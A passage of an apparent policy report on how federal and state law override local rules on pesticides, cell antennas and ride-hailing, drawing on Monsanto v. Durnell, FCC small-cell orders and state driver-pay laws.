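The justices held that FIFRA's label clause does not bar claims that a product was defectively designed, carelessly tested, or sold in breach of a warranty, because those claims do not require any particular words on a label. A claim that the maker failed to warn does concern the label, but it survives if the state's duty is equivalent to FIFRA's ban on "misbranded" pesticides, which include those without a necessary warning. The justices left lower courts to decide whether Texas law met that test. They also said lawsuits can help EPA by exposing dangers that nobody had yet traced to a pesticide.

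### Roundup and the cancer warning

John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about twenty years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. He sued Monsanto, Roundup's maker, in Missouri in 2019. The jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had no cancer warning. The jury rejected his claims of defective design and negligence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SCOTUS Holds FIFRA Expressly Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims*.

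On June 25, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the award by 7 to 2 in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion starts from a point that both sides accepted, that a state-law duty to warn is a labeling requirement. EPA may register a pesticide only after deciding that its label contains every necessary warning, and the maker must then use that label until EPA approves or orders a change. In the majority's view, the approved label, which had no cancer warning, was therefore itself the federal requirement, and Missouri was demanding something more. The majority distinguished *Bates* on the ground that EPA had not reviewed whether Strongarm worked but does review safety. It also relied on a 2008 decision that gave the same effect to federal approval of medical devices.

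Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented. Jackson thought the federal requirement was the ban on misbranding, which binds a company even after registration, and that Missouri's duty to warn merely matched it. Under FIFRA, registration is only initial evidence that a label complies, and it is no defense to an offense under the act. As an example, Jackson cited a Roundup label that EPA approved in 1999 without a warning about leaks. The agency later fined Monsanto for misbranding because the product could leak onto the user.

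Kavanaugh answered that the "no defense" clause applies only to EPA enforcement and is left over from the 1940s, when the government had to register whatever a company submitted. The federal government had also assured the justices that EPA does not bring misbranding cases over labels it has approved, but the leak case is hard to reconcile with that assurance. The majority argued more persuasively that a company should not have to pay damages for using a label the law required it to use. But Monsanto could have asked EPA for a different label, and Jackson counted at least six occasions on which the agency let manufacturers add a cancer warning for particular states without prior approval.

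Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority but doubted that an agency's decision should be able to displace state law at all, since the Constitution gives that force to laws that Congress passes.

Under the ruling, Missouri may ban Roundup outright, as a footnote in the majority opinion confirms, but it may not make Monsanto pay for leaving out a warning that EPA does not require. In most states, a town may neither ban Roundup nor impose that liability.

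Injured people can still sue over a pesticide's design, manufacture or testing, or over a broken warranty. Farmers like those in *Bates* can presumably still sue when a product ruins a crop and EPA never reviewed the claim on the label. Anyone may also petition EPA to change a label, according to the National Agricultural Law Center. These routes are less useful than the one the Court closed. Durnell's jury rejected the design claim, and the justices observed in *Bates* that most safety gains come from better warnings and instructions, not from changing the chemical. Many Roundup plaintiffs may settle instead. Earlier in 2026 a Missouri court gave preliminary approval to a settlement of around $7 billion proposed by Bayer, which owns Monsanto. The Center expects the Court's decision to affect suits over other pesticides too, such as paraquat and chlorpyrifos.

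### Liability shields

Pesticide makers had also asked legislators for this protection. In 2025 North Dakota and Georgia passed laws that make an EPA-approved label a sufficient warning of health risks. In Congress, negotiators removed similar language from a spending bill in January 2026, according to the Non-GMO Report's *Federal Bill Drops Pesticide Liability Protections*.

The House Agriculture Committee then put two clauses into the 2026 farm bill. In *Chemical Collision*, Coppess (2026) interprets the first as going well beyond labels, because it would have stopped states and courts from penalizing a manufacturer or holding it liable, in words broad enough to cover almost any award of damages. The second would have barred all local regulation of registered pesticides, including limits on spraying near schools and playgrounds. It would have imposed nationwide the ban that the model bill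 imposes state by state, and states like Maryland could no longer have chosen to allow local rules.

Supporters said the label clause would prevent "food supply mayhem", in the words of Agri-Pulse's *House votes to remove pesticide shield language from farm bill*. Opponents included Republicans from the Make America Healthy Again movement, which considers farm chemicals a danger to public health. On April 30 the House voted 280 to 142 for an amendment by Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, to strike both clauses, and then passed the bill.

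Eight weeks later, the *Durnell* decision gave manufacturers much of what the House had refused them, but it did not protect them from design claims. In August, Republican senators voted down an amendment to protect the right to sue, according to *Senate Republicans Vote Down Farm Bill Amendment On Pesticide Liability* (2026), from the news digest of the Society of Environmental Journalists. Each state still decides whether to bar local rules.

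### Whether federal review can stand in for local judgment

The case for central review of toxicology is strong. A town of 450 people cannot run animal studies or check a manufacturer's data. When Congress rewrote FIFRA in 1972, the Senate Agriculture Committee said that few if any local governments could afford expert regulation comparable to that of the states and the federal government. Local rules also create practical problems for growers. Pests and weeds cross town lines, and a farmer who finds insects in a field cannot wait 60 days for a permit to spray from the air. A farmer with land in three towns might also have to learn three sets of rules.

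EPA decides whether a product will generally cause unreasonable harm, weighing costs against benefits for the whole country. It does not decide most of what a town would want to decide, such as whether to spray upwind of a particular school or beside a particular well. The label can carry general instructions on such matters, and a state agency can add to them, but the model bill does not require the agency to do so. The Strongarm case shows how a national approval can miss local conditions that growers notice within a season. The warning about alkaline soil came after farmers who had that soil complained. However, EPA had skipped the relevant part of the review, so the case is weak evidence about its health assessments.

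Central review also has to be current, which is also a problem for the federal limits on radio waves from cell antennas. FIFRA requires EPA to review each registration every 15 years. EPA has reviewed glyphosate, Roundup's original active ingredient, more than once since first registering it in 1974. In 1985 agency scientists classified it as a possible human carcinogen after a study found kidney tumors in mice, and in 1991 EPA reclassified it as unlikely to cause cancer. In 1993 EPA renewed the registration, again without a cancer warning.

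In 2015 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". EPA reviewed the question and kept its contrary view in 2017, in 2019 and in an interim decision of January 2020. In 2022 a federal appeals court vacated the human-health part of that decision, finding that EPA had not followed its own guidelines for judging cancer evidence. EPA then withdrew the rest. Of the registration decisions that the majority listed in *Durnell*, the most recent one still in effect dates from 1993.

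None of this shows that EPA is wrong about glyphosate. Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union have reached the same conclusion as EPA. The international agency assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose, while EPA assesses whether it is likely to at the doses people encounter. A court can also fault an agency's reasoning even if its conclusion is correct.

The history does show that a label's legal force does not depend on the quality of the review behind it. The majority in *Durnell* answered the worry about outdated reviews by noting that companies must report new evidence of harm, EPA can demand more data, and anyone can petition for a change and go to court if EPA refuses. A lawsuit did overturn the 2020 decision, but Roundup's label stayed the same. A label displaces state warnings until EPA changes it, however old the last sound review is, so a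 town or jury that doubts the review has to wait for the next one.

Lawsuits had more effect on what gardeners could buy. Monsanto has phased glyphosate out of its Roundup products for home use, which Bayer attributed to the cost of litigation, not to doubts about safety. Gardeners lost a useful product without any benefit if EPA is right about glyphosate, but if it is wrong, the suits reduced their exposure even though the label stayed the same.

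No study has measured the health effect of barring local pesticide rules. Researchers on gun laws can compare death counts by county and year, but pesticide exposure leaves no such record. Cancers also take decades to appear, and few towns had pesticide rules before the states banned them. Researchers could compare Montgomery County with similar suburbs in states that bar local rules, but they would first have to measure how much people spray, because any change in illness would come much later. For now, claims that state bans on local rules protect the food supply or damage health rest on argument.

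The next federal reviews may also come later than planned. Congress originally gave EPA until October 2022 to finish its first round of reviews of older pesticides, then extended the deadline to October 2026. The farm bill that negotiators settled late in 2026 would delay reviews to 2031, according to Common Dreams' *The Farm Bill Deal Is Still a Chemical Industry Wish List* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill.

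## Cell antennas: federal limits on local siting decisions

Congress lets towns and cities decide where cell antennas go, but the Telecommunications Act of 1996 bars them from rejecting an antenna "on the basis of the environmental effects of radio frequency emissions" if it meets the exposure limits of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Courts treat health effects as environmental effects. A residents' group in Santa Fe, New Mexico, argued that this restriction was unconstitutional. Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues (2022), in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, urged the U.S. Supreme Court not to take the case, and the Court declined it.

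The rest of the provision, section 332(c)(7), mostly preserves local zoning, but a town may not discriminate unreasonably between competing carriers or effectively prohibit wireless service. It must decide within a reasonable time, give any refusal in writing and support it with substantial evidence. According to an older FCC summary, carriers take most disputes to court, though they can bring emissions disputes to the agency instead.

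Section 253 of the same act covers telephone service of every kind. It bars state and local rules that prohibit, or have the effect of prohibiting, "any entity" from offering service, but lets local governments manage their streets and charge fair compensation for their use.

A town may still ask whether an antenna meets the federal limits. Chino Hills, California, requires every applicant to prove this but cannot set a stricter standard, according to the city's *Can the City regulate radio frequency emission levels from wireless antennas?* Texas cities have less power to gather information about self-driving cars. But a board that cites emissions as a reason for refusing an antenna is likely to lose in court. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled against Loudoun County, Virginia, on one application because the county board had listed emissions among its reasons. Residents who worry about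 emissions therefore have an incentive to complain about an antenna's looks instead, and officials learn less about what bothers them.

A city that breaks these rules risks much less than a Florida city that passes a gun ordinance. In a 2005 case against Rancho Palos Verdes, California, the Supreme Court held that applicants who win under section 332(c)(7) cannot use the federal civil rights law to collect damages and legal fees. Courts usually order the city to issue the permit.

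### Deadlines and fees

Congress did not say how long a "reasonable" time was. In 2009 the FCC gave local governments 90 days to decide on equipment for an existing structure and 150 days for a new tower. Arlington, Texas, challenged the agency's authority to interpret the provision and lost in the Supreme Court in 2013.

In 2012 Congress went further for existing towers, providing that local governments "may not deny, and shall approve" changes that do not substantially alter a tower's dimensions (FCC, *Build America*, 2025). Under the FCC's rules, a change is substantial if it exceeds set limits on height or width, requires digging outside the site, or spoils a disguise, such as a tower's resemblance to a tree. A federal order that local governments approve applications resembles the commandeering that *Murphy v. NCAA* forbids. The FCC avoided this problem by treating an application as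 granted if the locality does not act within 60 days. A federal appeals court accepted this approach in 2015 because it does not require local officials to do anything.

The FCC's 2018 order on small cells set prices as well as deadlines. Small cells are antennas of up to three cubic feet that carriers put on streetlights and utility poles to add capacity over a few hundred feet of street. Local governments got 60 days to decide on a small cell for an existing structure and 90 days for one on a new pole. The FCC presumed that the following fees were lawful:

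- $500 for an application covering up to five small cells, and $100 for each additional one
- $1,000 for a new pole
- $270 a year per small cell, including rent for a city-owned pole

A city can charge more only if the fee roughly matches its reasonable costs and competitors pay the same. San José, California, had just negotiated much higher rents with carriers and planned to spend the money on internet access for poor households.

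The FCC defended the fee limits by arguing that carriers have to serve the biggest cities at almost any price, so high fees there leave less money for building elsewhere. It also rejected some courts' test of whether a refusal left a significant gap in coverage. In the FCC's reading, a city effectively prohibits service if it "materially inhibits" a carrier from improving its network, even where phones already work.

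The order also narrowed the proprietary exception. Cities argued that they rented out their streetlights as owners, like any landlord. The FCC replied that a city acts as a regulator when it controls the poles along its streets. In *City of Portland v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, reasoning that cities manage their streets for the public and not for profit. It upheld the deadlines and, by 2 to 1, the fee limits. Judge Daniel Bress, dissenting on the fees, thought the FCC had not shown that every fee above cost prohibits service. This seems right for a rich city where carriers would build anyway, but the majority accepted the FCC's argument that such fees, taken together, hinder service across the country.

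The judges struck down two of the FCC's limits on local rules about the appearance of small cells. One would have stopped cities from holding small cells to stricter standards than other equipment on the street, and the other would have required every standard to be "objective". Under the ruling, cities can still use some judgment about how small cells look.

The 2018 order may be more vulnerable now than when it was issued. In 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that trial judges in civil cases need not accept an agency's reading of a statute just because no court overturned it on direct review. A city sued by a carrier can now ask the judge to decide independently what "prohibit" means.

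### The proposals since 2025

In September 2025 the FCC proposed tightening the limits on local permitting and asked whether to extend them to large towers. It also sought comment on fees, delays, appearance rules and a "rocket docket" for disputes, according to an FCC release. Under the 2018 order, a city that misses a deadline is presumed to be in violation, but the carrier still has to go to court. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Agenda Targets November to Finalize Wireless Siting Rules* (2026) reported that the FCC might make the most important change, which is to treat an application as approved if the city misses the deadline. A short-staffed planning office that fell behind would then lose its say over the tower.

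The proposal also responds to a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision on disguised towers, which rejected the FCC's narrow definition of a disguise because the agency had adopted it without first taking public comment. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, told the FCC that the decision made it easier for cities to treat rules about appearance as rules about disguise, and so to refuse upgrades. National groups representing cities, counties and mayors objected to the whole proposal. They complained that the FCC had mischaracterized how local governments manage streets, according to *joint comments in fcc wireless nprm* from NATOA, an association of local telecommunications officials.

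The FCC's agenda projected final rules for November 2, 2026, but the agency said its dates could change. On November 19, the investment newsletter article *The FCC Just Erased Environmental Review for Most New Cell Sites* (Gayed, 2026) described a different order as the biggest permitting cut for wireless since the first Trump administration, so the final rules had probably not come out by then.

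In June 2026, all three commissioners approved a separate proposal covering cables (FCC 2026). Before the vote, Law360's *FCC Considering 120-Day Deadline For Permit Approvals* reported that the agency planned to presume that a locality had effectively prohibited service if it made no decision within four months. The National Association of Counties' *FCC considers preemption of local authorities in broadband permitting process* (2026) argued that counties were partners in building networks and that uniform rules would slow the work. In November, *ISPs, Cities Still Miles Apart on Permitting* (Neenan 2026) found internet providers and cities no closer to agreement. By then, an executive order of December 2025 had also given the FCC a part in the campaign against state AI laws.

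The order that Gayed described cuts back the federal government's own review of cell sites. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions, and the FCC had long applied it to sites that carriers build under its licenses. On September 30, 2026, the commissioners voted to end this review for most sites that do not need federal registration, which is generally required for towers taller than about 200 feet. The order takes effect on December 17, although some of the revised procedures await separate approval. It leaves in place the exposure limits, the review of registered towers, and duties under the laws on historic sites and endangered species. The FCC also dropped a requirement for local public notice where its review continues. Residents thus lose a federal source of information while the agency is proposing to limit what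 local officials may do.

### How much the limits helped build-out

FCC officials credit the 2018 rules with speeding up construction. They cite figures from CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, showing that the number of small cells has grown by 110 percent since 2018 and that the total number of cell sites in operation rose by 24 percent.

Much of this growth may have had other causes. Carriers were launching 5G, which needs more antennas in dense areas, and would have built many of them anyway. States were also passing their own small-cell laws, and by April 2019 West Virginia had become the 22nd to do so. Some went further than the FCC, such as Texas, which in 2017 capped a city's yearly charge for use of its streets at $250 per small cell. A better test would compare cities whose fees and deadlines already met the 2018 standard with cities that had to change theirs.

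The FCC's 2018 forecast relied on a study from Corning, a maker of fiber-optic cable, which estimated that the order would save carriers about $2 billion in fees and lead to $2.4 billion in new investment. Those savings were less than 1 percent of the roughly $275 billion the industry then expected to spend on 5G. Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel, who dissented in part, pointed out that the order contained no commitment from carriers to spend the savings in rural areas. Small cells also do little for places without service, because each one covers only a short distance.

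The estimates for the 2026 environmental order differ even more. In a fact sheet on the draft, the FCC said the order would unlock "billions of dollars in economic activity". According to Gayed, a study in the agency's record put the harm from environmental review at $7.5 billion over 2025 to 2035, with an average delay of five months per project. The FCC's economists estimated the gain at $169.5 million for 2026 through 2030, covering about 13,000 large cell sites a year that would no longer need review. The difference in periods is too small to explain a gap of more than forty times.

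Faster permits probably have value, especially where a city has delayed an application for a year. Carriers save money, and customers in busy areas get faster service sooner. But there is no good estimate of how many antennas the federal limits on cities added, or how many people gained coverage as a result.

### What cities may offer, and networks they may not build

Neither the 1996 act nor the 2018 order sets a minimum fee or review time, so a city may lease its poles for a dollar, waive application fees or approve a small cell the same day. It may also install empty conduit for carriers to use, or pay for antennas in neighborhoods that carriers have ignored. The FCC praises cities that try to attract carriers, and its chairman, Brendan Carr, has called Sioux Falls, South Dakota, a leader in modernizing permits. The main federal limit on such help is that a city may not unreasonably favor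 one carrier over its competitors.

But about sixteen states ban or restrict municipal broadband, in which a city builds its own network and sells internet service to its residents. In 1997 Missouri barred its cities from selling telecommunications service. A group of cities and their utilities asked the FCC to override the ban because section 253 protects "any entity" that wants to offer service. The FCC thought the ban was bad policy but concluded that it had no power to override it.

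The Supreme Court agreed in *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), by 8 to 1. The justices held that Congress must be unmistakably clear when it limits a state's power over its own cities, and that "any entity" was not clear enough. They added that overriding the ban might achieve little, because a city depends on its state for money and legal powers. Federal silence had left Casey free to regulate pesticides in *Mortier*, and it left Missouri free to stop its cities from competing in *Nixon*, so both decisions let the state keep final authority over its towns.

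The FCC tried again in 2015 by overriding laws in Tennessee and North Carolina that stopped city networks in Chattanooga and Wilson from expanding to neighboring communities. A federal appeals court reversed the agency in 2016. Colorado has since repealed its restrictions, in 2023, as did Minnesota in 2024.

Supporters of the bans say that cities risk taxpayers' money and compete unfairly with companies they also regulate. Some evidence supports the financial concern. *Municipal Fiber in the United States* (Yoo and Pfenninger, 2017) examined twenty city networks that reported separate accounts and found that eleven were losing cash and only two were on track to recover their costs. Provo, Utah, borrowed about $39 million to build its network and sold it to Google for one dollar in 2013. Chattanooga's network, however, offered gigabit speeds across its service area years before most private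 companies did, and a city may accept a loss on broadband as it does on a library.

States with these bans usually let cities subsidize a private network, which also puts taxpayers' money at risk. The bans therefore protect private companies from competition as well as taxpayers from losses. Cities in these states can promote the technology mostly by helping the companies that sell it.

### The 1996 exposure limits

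The FCC's limits on radio waves rest on experiments in which animals began to behave differently when their bodies absorbed about 4 watts per kilogram, enough to warm them. The FCC set the limit for the public fifty times lower, at 0.08 watts per kilogram averaged over the whole body. Honigman's *Local Governments Cannot Regulate Environmental Effects of Cellular Telephone Towers* reports that the agency incorporated limits from the National Council on Radiation Protection, which Congress chartered, and that a federal appeals court upheld the guidelines.

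In 2013 the FCC asked whether its exposure limits needed revision, and in December 2019 it closed the inquiry without changing them. The Environmental Health Trust, an advocacy group, and others sued. In *Environmental Health Trust v. FCC* (2021), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2 to 1 that the agency had not adequately explained its decision. The FCC had relied on brief statements from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and had not answered evidence of harms other than cancer at exposures below the limits. It also had not properly addressed children, long-term exposure, the spread of wireless devices since 1996 or effects on the environment. The majority found the FCC's answer on cancer adequate. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the agency could rely on the FDA's expertise.

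The judges took "no position in the scientific debate" and left in force the 1996 limits, which still apply. They sent the matter back to the FCC without a deadline, and by late 2025, four years later, the agency had not published the missing explanation. In January 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services said it would do its own study of cellphone radiation.

As with glyphosate, a ruling against the agency's reasoning does not settle whether its conclusion is wrong. Most evidence on people concerns phones, which expose the head far more than a distant antenna does. In 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which later classified glyphosate, called radio waves "possibly carcinogenic", mainly because of studies of heavy phone users. In one of a set of reviews later commissioned by the World Health Organization, Karipidis and colleagues (2024) examined 63 studies of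 people and concluded, with moderate certainty, that phone use probably does not raise the risk of brain cancer. They reached the same conclusion about whether exposure from broadcast towers and cell antennas raises the risk of childhood leukemia. They found no eligible studies of whether antennas raise the risk of the main cancers in adults.

Animal studies are less reassuring. Mevissen and colleagues (2025), in another of the commissioned reviews, found high-certainty evidence that radio waves increase one kind of heart tumor and one kind of brain tumor in male rats. Much of that evidence comes from a U.S. government experiment that exposed rats' whole bodies to between 19 and 75 times the public limit, and the exposed males lived longer than unexposed males. An Italian experiment reported heart tumors in male rats at levels close to the limit. Reviewers of studies on male fertility, one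 of the harms at issue in the D.C. Circuit case, found lower pregnancy rates in animals but called the evidence on men very uncertain. Some scientists, including Ronald Melnick, a toxicologist who helped design the U.S. experiment, argue that the commissioned reviews have serious flaws and cannot show that current exposures are safe.

The evidence gives little reason to expect harm from antennas that meet the FCC's limits, because exposure at street level is typically hundreds or thousands of times below them. The evidence is weaker for long-term effects other than cancer, where the court found the FCC's explanation inadequate.

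A town cannot act on that uncertainty, because the FCC's limits, like an old pesticide label, stay binding whether or not the agency has justified keeping them. Lawsuits are not much of an alternative, since federal appeals courts ruled in 2010 and 2022 that the FCC's limits on phones preempt state claims that would hold makers liable for emissions the agency allows.

A local government can sometimes set a stricter limit as a landlord. A school district in Ardsley, New York, leased a high school roof to Sprint on condition that emissions stay below a stricter limit than the federal one. In *Sprint Spectrum v. Mills* (2002), a federal appeals court held that the 1996 act did not displace the condition, because the district was acting as the owner of a building. The *City of Portland* decision later removed much of this option for poles along a street, but it did not cover school roofs. A carrier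 can also avoid such a condition by renting a nearby roof instead.

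## Ride-hailing and gig work: state laws that replace city rules

American cities have licensed taxis for about a century, so city councils were the first to set rules for Uber and Lyft drivers when the companies began selling rides through phone apps around 2012. Within five years, most states had taken that power away from the cities. A ride-hailing company that dislikes a city's terms can switch off its app there overnight and switch it on again when the rules change, whereas a phone carrier has to sue or give up customers for years.

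### Austin

Uber and Lyft launched in Austin without permission in 2014, and that fall the city legalized them under temporary rules. The permanent ordinance required fingerprint-based criminal checks and limited drivers to 12 hours on the app in any 24. The companies preferred to search commercial databases by name, which takes less time when signing up a new driver. Lyft said the city's rules made it harder for part-time drivers to get on the road.

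A political committee backed by Uber and Lyft gathered signatures to put a repeal on the Austin ballot, and the companies spent more than $8 million on the campaign. On May 7, 2016, voters kept the fingerprint rule by 56 to 44 percent, with turnout of about 17 percent, according to Austin Monitor's *Prop 1 ride-hailing measure is soundly defeated* (2016). Both companies shut down in the city two days later. Institute for Justice's *Over 10,000 Uber and Lyft Drivers Not Working* (2016), from a libertarian law firm, emphasized the harm to drivers, some of whom supported families on the work.

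Smaller services, including a nonprofit called RideAustin, accepted the fingerprint rule and took over part of the market. Hampshire and colleagues surveyed former Uber and Lyft riders in Austin and found that about four in ten had moved to another ride service. A similar share had gone back to driving themselves, and only about 3 percent had switched to public transit.

In Houston, which also required fingerprints, Lyft left and Uber stayed. Uber threatened to leave in April 2016 but never did, so the rule did not make the business impossible. Houston was then one of only two American cities where Uber worked under such a rule (Mekelburg, 2016); the other was New York. Austin was probably just small enough for the companies to give up while they went to the legislature.

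Uber had 26 lobbyists in Texas for the 2017 legislative session, according to *Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018), a critical study by the workers' rights group National Employment Law Project and an ally. On May 29, 2017, Governor Greg Abbott signed a bill that made the regulation of ride-hailing "an exclusive power and function of this state". Abbott said a patchwork of local rules was driving businesses out of Texas. The law voided rules in 20 cities, and Uber and Lyft returned to Austin.

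The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 100* (2017) replaces city rules with state standards. Ride-hailing companies need a state permit and insurance, and they must check each driver's record every year against commercial databases and the national sex-offender list. They must also suspend a driver while they investigate a complaint of intoxication. But the law does not require fingerprinting or limit drivers' hours. In 2018 Uber set its own 12-hour limit, which does not count time a driver spends on a rival app.

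Cities also lost the means to check whether the new rules work. A Texas city gets trip data only if the company agrees to share it, and the public cannot obtain the records that companies give to state agencies. Cities may still contract with ride-hailing companies to coordinate large events if they offer every company comparable terms. The law does not stop a city from subsidizing rides.

### How the state laws spread

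State laws overriding local ride-hailing rules spread across the country in about four years, while state bans on local gun rules took about 25. Borkholder and colleagues counted 41 states that had removed some or all local power over ride-hailing by January 2018. The labor law scholar Gali Racabi counted 42 at around the same time. According to Racabi's *State TNC and MC Legislation*, the laws usually exempt airports and ordinary traffic rules, and a few let a city ban ride-hailing but not regulate it in any other way.

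Illinois chose floor preemption instead, so Chicago may add its own requirements. New York's 2017 law exempted New York City, which later became the first American city to set minimum pay for app drivers.

Like Abbott, companies defended the bans by objecting to a patchwork of local rules. Borkholder and colleagues replied that a company whose software can reportedly change prices every three minutes can cope with different city rules. That is a fair answer about compliance costs, but it does not help a driver who drops off a passenger in the next suburb and needs a second license to pick up another there. Regional licensing would solve that problem, as would a state rule requiring cities to honor their neighbors' licenses. Neither would require a ban on local rules about pay or working hours.

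Emails that Borkholder and colleagues obtained show how closely the companies worked with legislators. In Florida, the staff of the sponsoring senator sent Uber a first version of the bill and called it "our Uber language". Uber wrote or helped write the first drafts in Ohio and Oregon. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which publishes the model ban on local pesticide rules, had circulated a model ride-hailing bill in 2014. Companies often help draft bills, which does not make the bills bad. But most legislators lacked the cities' decades of experience with taxis, so they depended more on what the companies told them.

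### Bills that make workers contractors

The companies also had reason to prefer state legislatures over city councils because states and the federal government decide who counts as an employee. Employees are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime, unemployment insurance and compensation for injuries at work, while independent contractors generally are not. Borkholder and colleagues cite estimates that treating drivers as employees would add about 30 percent to the companies' operating costs.

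Racabi found that 32 of the state ride-hailing laws addressed drivers' employment status, usually by strengthening the case that they are contractors. Texas considers drivers contractors "for all purposes" if the company does not set their hours, confine them to a territory or stop them from working elsewhere, and if both sides agree to contractor status in writing. Uber and Lyft already worked roughly this way. These laws displaced state rules as well as city ones. In 2015 Alaska's labor department told Uber that it had to pay into the state's workers' compensation system as an employer, and in 2017 the legislature passed a law declaring that drivers are not employees.

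Handy, an app for booking house cleaners and repair workers, then promoted bills covering gig work generally. By the end of 2018, seven states had passed such laws: Arizona, Florida, Indiana, Iowa, Kentucky, Tennessee and Utah. NELP reported in *Rights at Risk* (2019) that Handy and other gig companies helped draft the bills, and objected that the bills' legal test merely restates how the companies already operate. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, valued the bills for giving companies clear guidance.

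In New York, Handy circulated a draft proposal that would classify workers as contractors and give them benefits they could carry from one app to another. NELP put the contributions in such proposals at around 2 percent of workers' income, a fraction of what an employer pays.

Many drivers want flexible hours. Chen, Chevalier, Rossi and Oehlsen (2019) used Uber drivers' hourly records to estimate the lowest pay each driver would accept at different times of the week. They concluded that drivers gain more than twice as much from choosing their hours as they would from a less flexible arrangement. Two of the four had worked for Uber, which supplied the data. The finding supports flexible hours, but a law could protect them and still require a minimum wage or injury insurance.

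### Florida cities that paid for Uber rides

In March 2016 Altamonte Springs, a city of about 44,000 near Orlando, began paying 20 percent of the fare for Uber trips within its limits and 25 percent for trips to or from its commuter rail station. The regional bus agency had just dropped a plan for on-demand buses, and the city wanted a cheaper substitute. Four neighboring cities joined that year.

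Florida's ban on local ride-hailing rules passed the state house 115 to 0 and took effect on July 1, 2017. Florida Statutes' *Transportation network companies* (2017) bars cities from taxing or licensing ride-hailing companies or subjecting them to any "rate, entry, operation, or other requirement". A month later, the five cities extended their Uber discount to trips between them. They spent about $330,000 on more than 185,000 trips from August 2017 to July 2018, according to City of Altamonte Springs' *City of Altamonte and Uber partnership*. Altamonte Springs could therefore subsidize Uber rides, but it could not require drivers to pass a fingerprint check.

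The discount ended in July 2018. The five cities considered a successor but do not appear to have started one. By September 2025 Altamonte Springs was running free self-driving shuttles instead and planned to extend them to the rail station, according to News 6's *Altamonte plans to expand autonomous shuttle service to SunRail station* (2025).

The city compared its average cost of $1.77 a trip with the $400,000 it takes to run a bus route for a year. The comparison makes the discount look more cost-effective than it was, because many of those passengers would have taken an Uber anyway and the city does not know how many. The city also reports a 74 percent increase in Uber trips during the first year, when Uber was growing quickly almost everywhere. But the cities did learn how many trips people took and where, information they could not have required Uber to provide after July 2017.

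The transit agency in Pinellas County, Florida, paid the first $5 of certain Uber rides and cancelled a little-used bus route to fund it. Streetsblog California's *Are Uber and Lyft the Future of Transit?* (2019) put the cost of the route at $160,000. The route carried fewer than 30 trips a day, according to TransitCenter's *The Future of Transit Isn't a $5 Discount on Uber Trips*. If $160,000 was the yearly cost, each bus trip cost more than $14, so the $5 subsidy was a reasonable idea. State senator Jeff Brandes supported the subsidy and also sponsored the senate version of the ban on local rules.

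Florida's statute bars local rules but also sets state requirements for the companies. It requires $1 million of liability coverage during a ride, compared with the $125,000 per person and $250,000 per accident that the state required of taxis. It also forbids companies to show officials a false version of the app, as Uber had done in Portland, Oregon, and other cities to avoid inspectors. A company that fails its audit on background checks is fined $10,000 the first time and $20,000 the next, amounts that are unlikely to deter Uber.

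### Washington and Minnesota trade city rules for driver pay

Seattle had set its own minimum pay for drivers before Washington state took over the subject in 2022. The state law requires companies to pay drivers a minimum for each trip, gives drivers paid sick leave and compensation for injuries, and keeps them classified as contractors. It started Seattle drivers at 59 cents a minute and $1.38 a mile, matching the city's standard, and set lower rates for the rest of the state, where drivers previously had no minimum. The state labor department raises the rates each year with inflation.

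In return, the companies got a ban on new local rules. Revised Code of Washington's *Preemption* (2022) lets Seattle keep enforcing the licensing rules it had at the start of 2022, but allows changes only to conform with state law. The city may not raise its taxes on rides, and it can increase a fee that pays for enforcement only if it shows the state that the fee does not cover the city's costs.

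Minnesota's bargain was harder fought. Governor Tim Walz vetoed a statewide pay bill in 2023, and in March 2024 the Minneapolis city council set minimum driver pay at $1.40 a mile and 51 cents a minute. Lyft said it would leave the city, and Uber said it would leave the metropolitan area. The council twice postponed the ordinance. In May, Democratic legislators and Walz agreed on a statewide rate lower than the city's and a ban on city rules, and the companies stayed. Democrats had previously considered it unacceptable to block Minneapolis from setting pay, according to Nesterak (2024), in *Here's what's in the bill regulating Uber and Lyft driver pay*.

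The table shows the rates reported in Nesterak and Bloomberg Government's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Set for Pay Raise After Minnesota Bill Passes* (2024) and the pay they imply for a five-mile, 15-minute ride.

| Where | Per mile | Per minute | Pay for the ride |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minnesota (state law) | $1.28 | $0.31 | $11.05 |
| Minneapolis (ordinance, never in force) | $1.40 | $0.51 | $14.65 |
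| Washington outside Seattle | $1.31 | $0.38 | $12.25 |
| Seattle | $1.55 | $0.66 | $17.65 |
| New York City | $1.36 | $0.58 | $15.50 |

Minnesota's rates are weaker than they look because a company has to meet them only on average over a pay period of up to two weeks, whereas Washington's apply to every trip.

In a study for the state, the economists James Parrott and Michael Reich had calculated that Twin Cities drivers needed at least 89 cents a mile and 49 cents a minute to earn the Minneapolis minimum wage after expenses. The legislature chose a higher rate per mile and a lower one per minute, so the state's formula pays less than the study's on rides slower than about 28 miles an hour, which would include many within the city. Estimates of drivers' average raise ranged from 14 to 20 percent. When the rates took effect in December 2024, an Uber spokeswoman told the Star Tribune that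 fares could rise by up to 25 percent.

Only the state labor department can enforce the pay rates, and cities may not demand data on the subjects the law covers. But under Minnesota Legislature's *Transportation Network Companies*, a city that licenses a ride-hailing company may still revoke the license if the company breaks the state's rules. A company that underpays drivers therefore risks losing its largest market in the state.

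Minneapolis council members claimed that their ordinance made the statewide law possible. The timing supports their claim, since Walz had rejected a driver pay bill a year earlier, when no city was about to lose Uber. The companies' threat to leave also lowered the rate. Under the state law, if the state's rate falls behind drivers' costs, Minneapolis can't pass a higher one to force the legislature to act again.

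### California's Proposition 22

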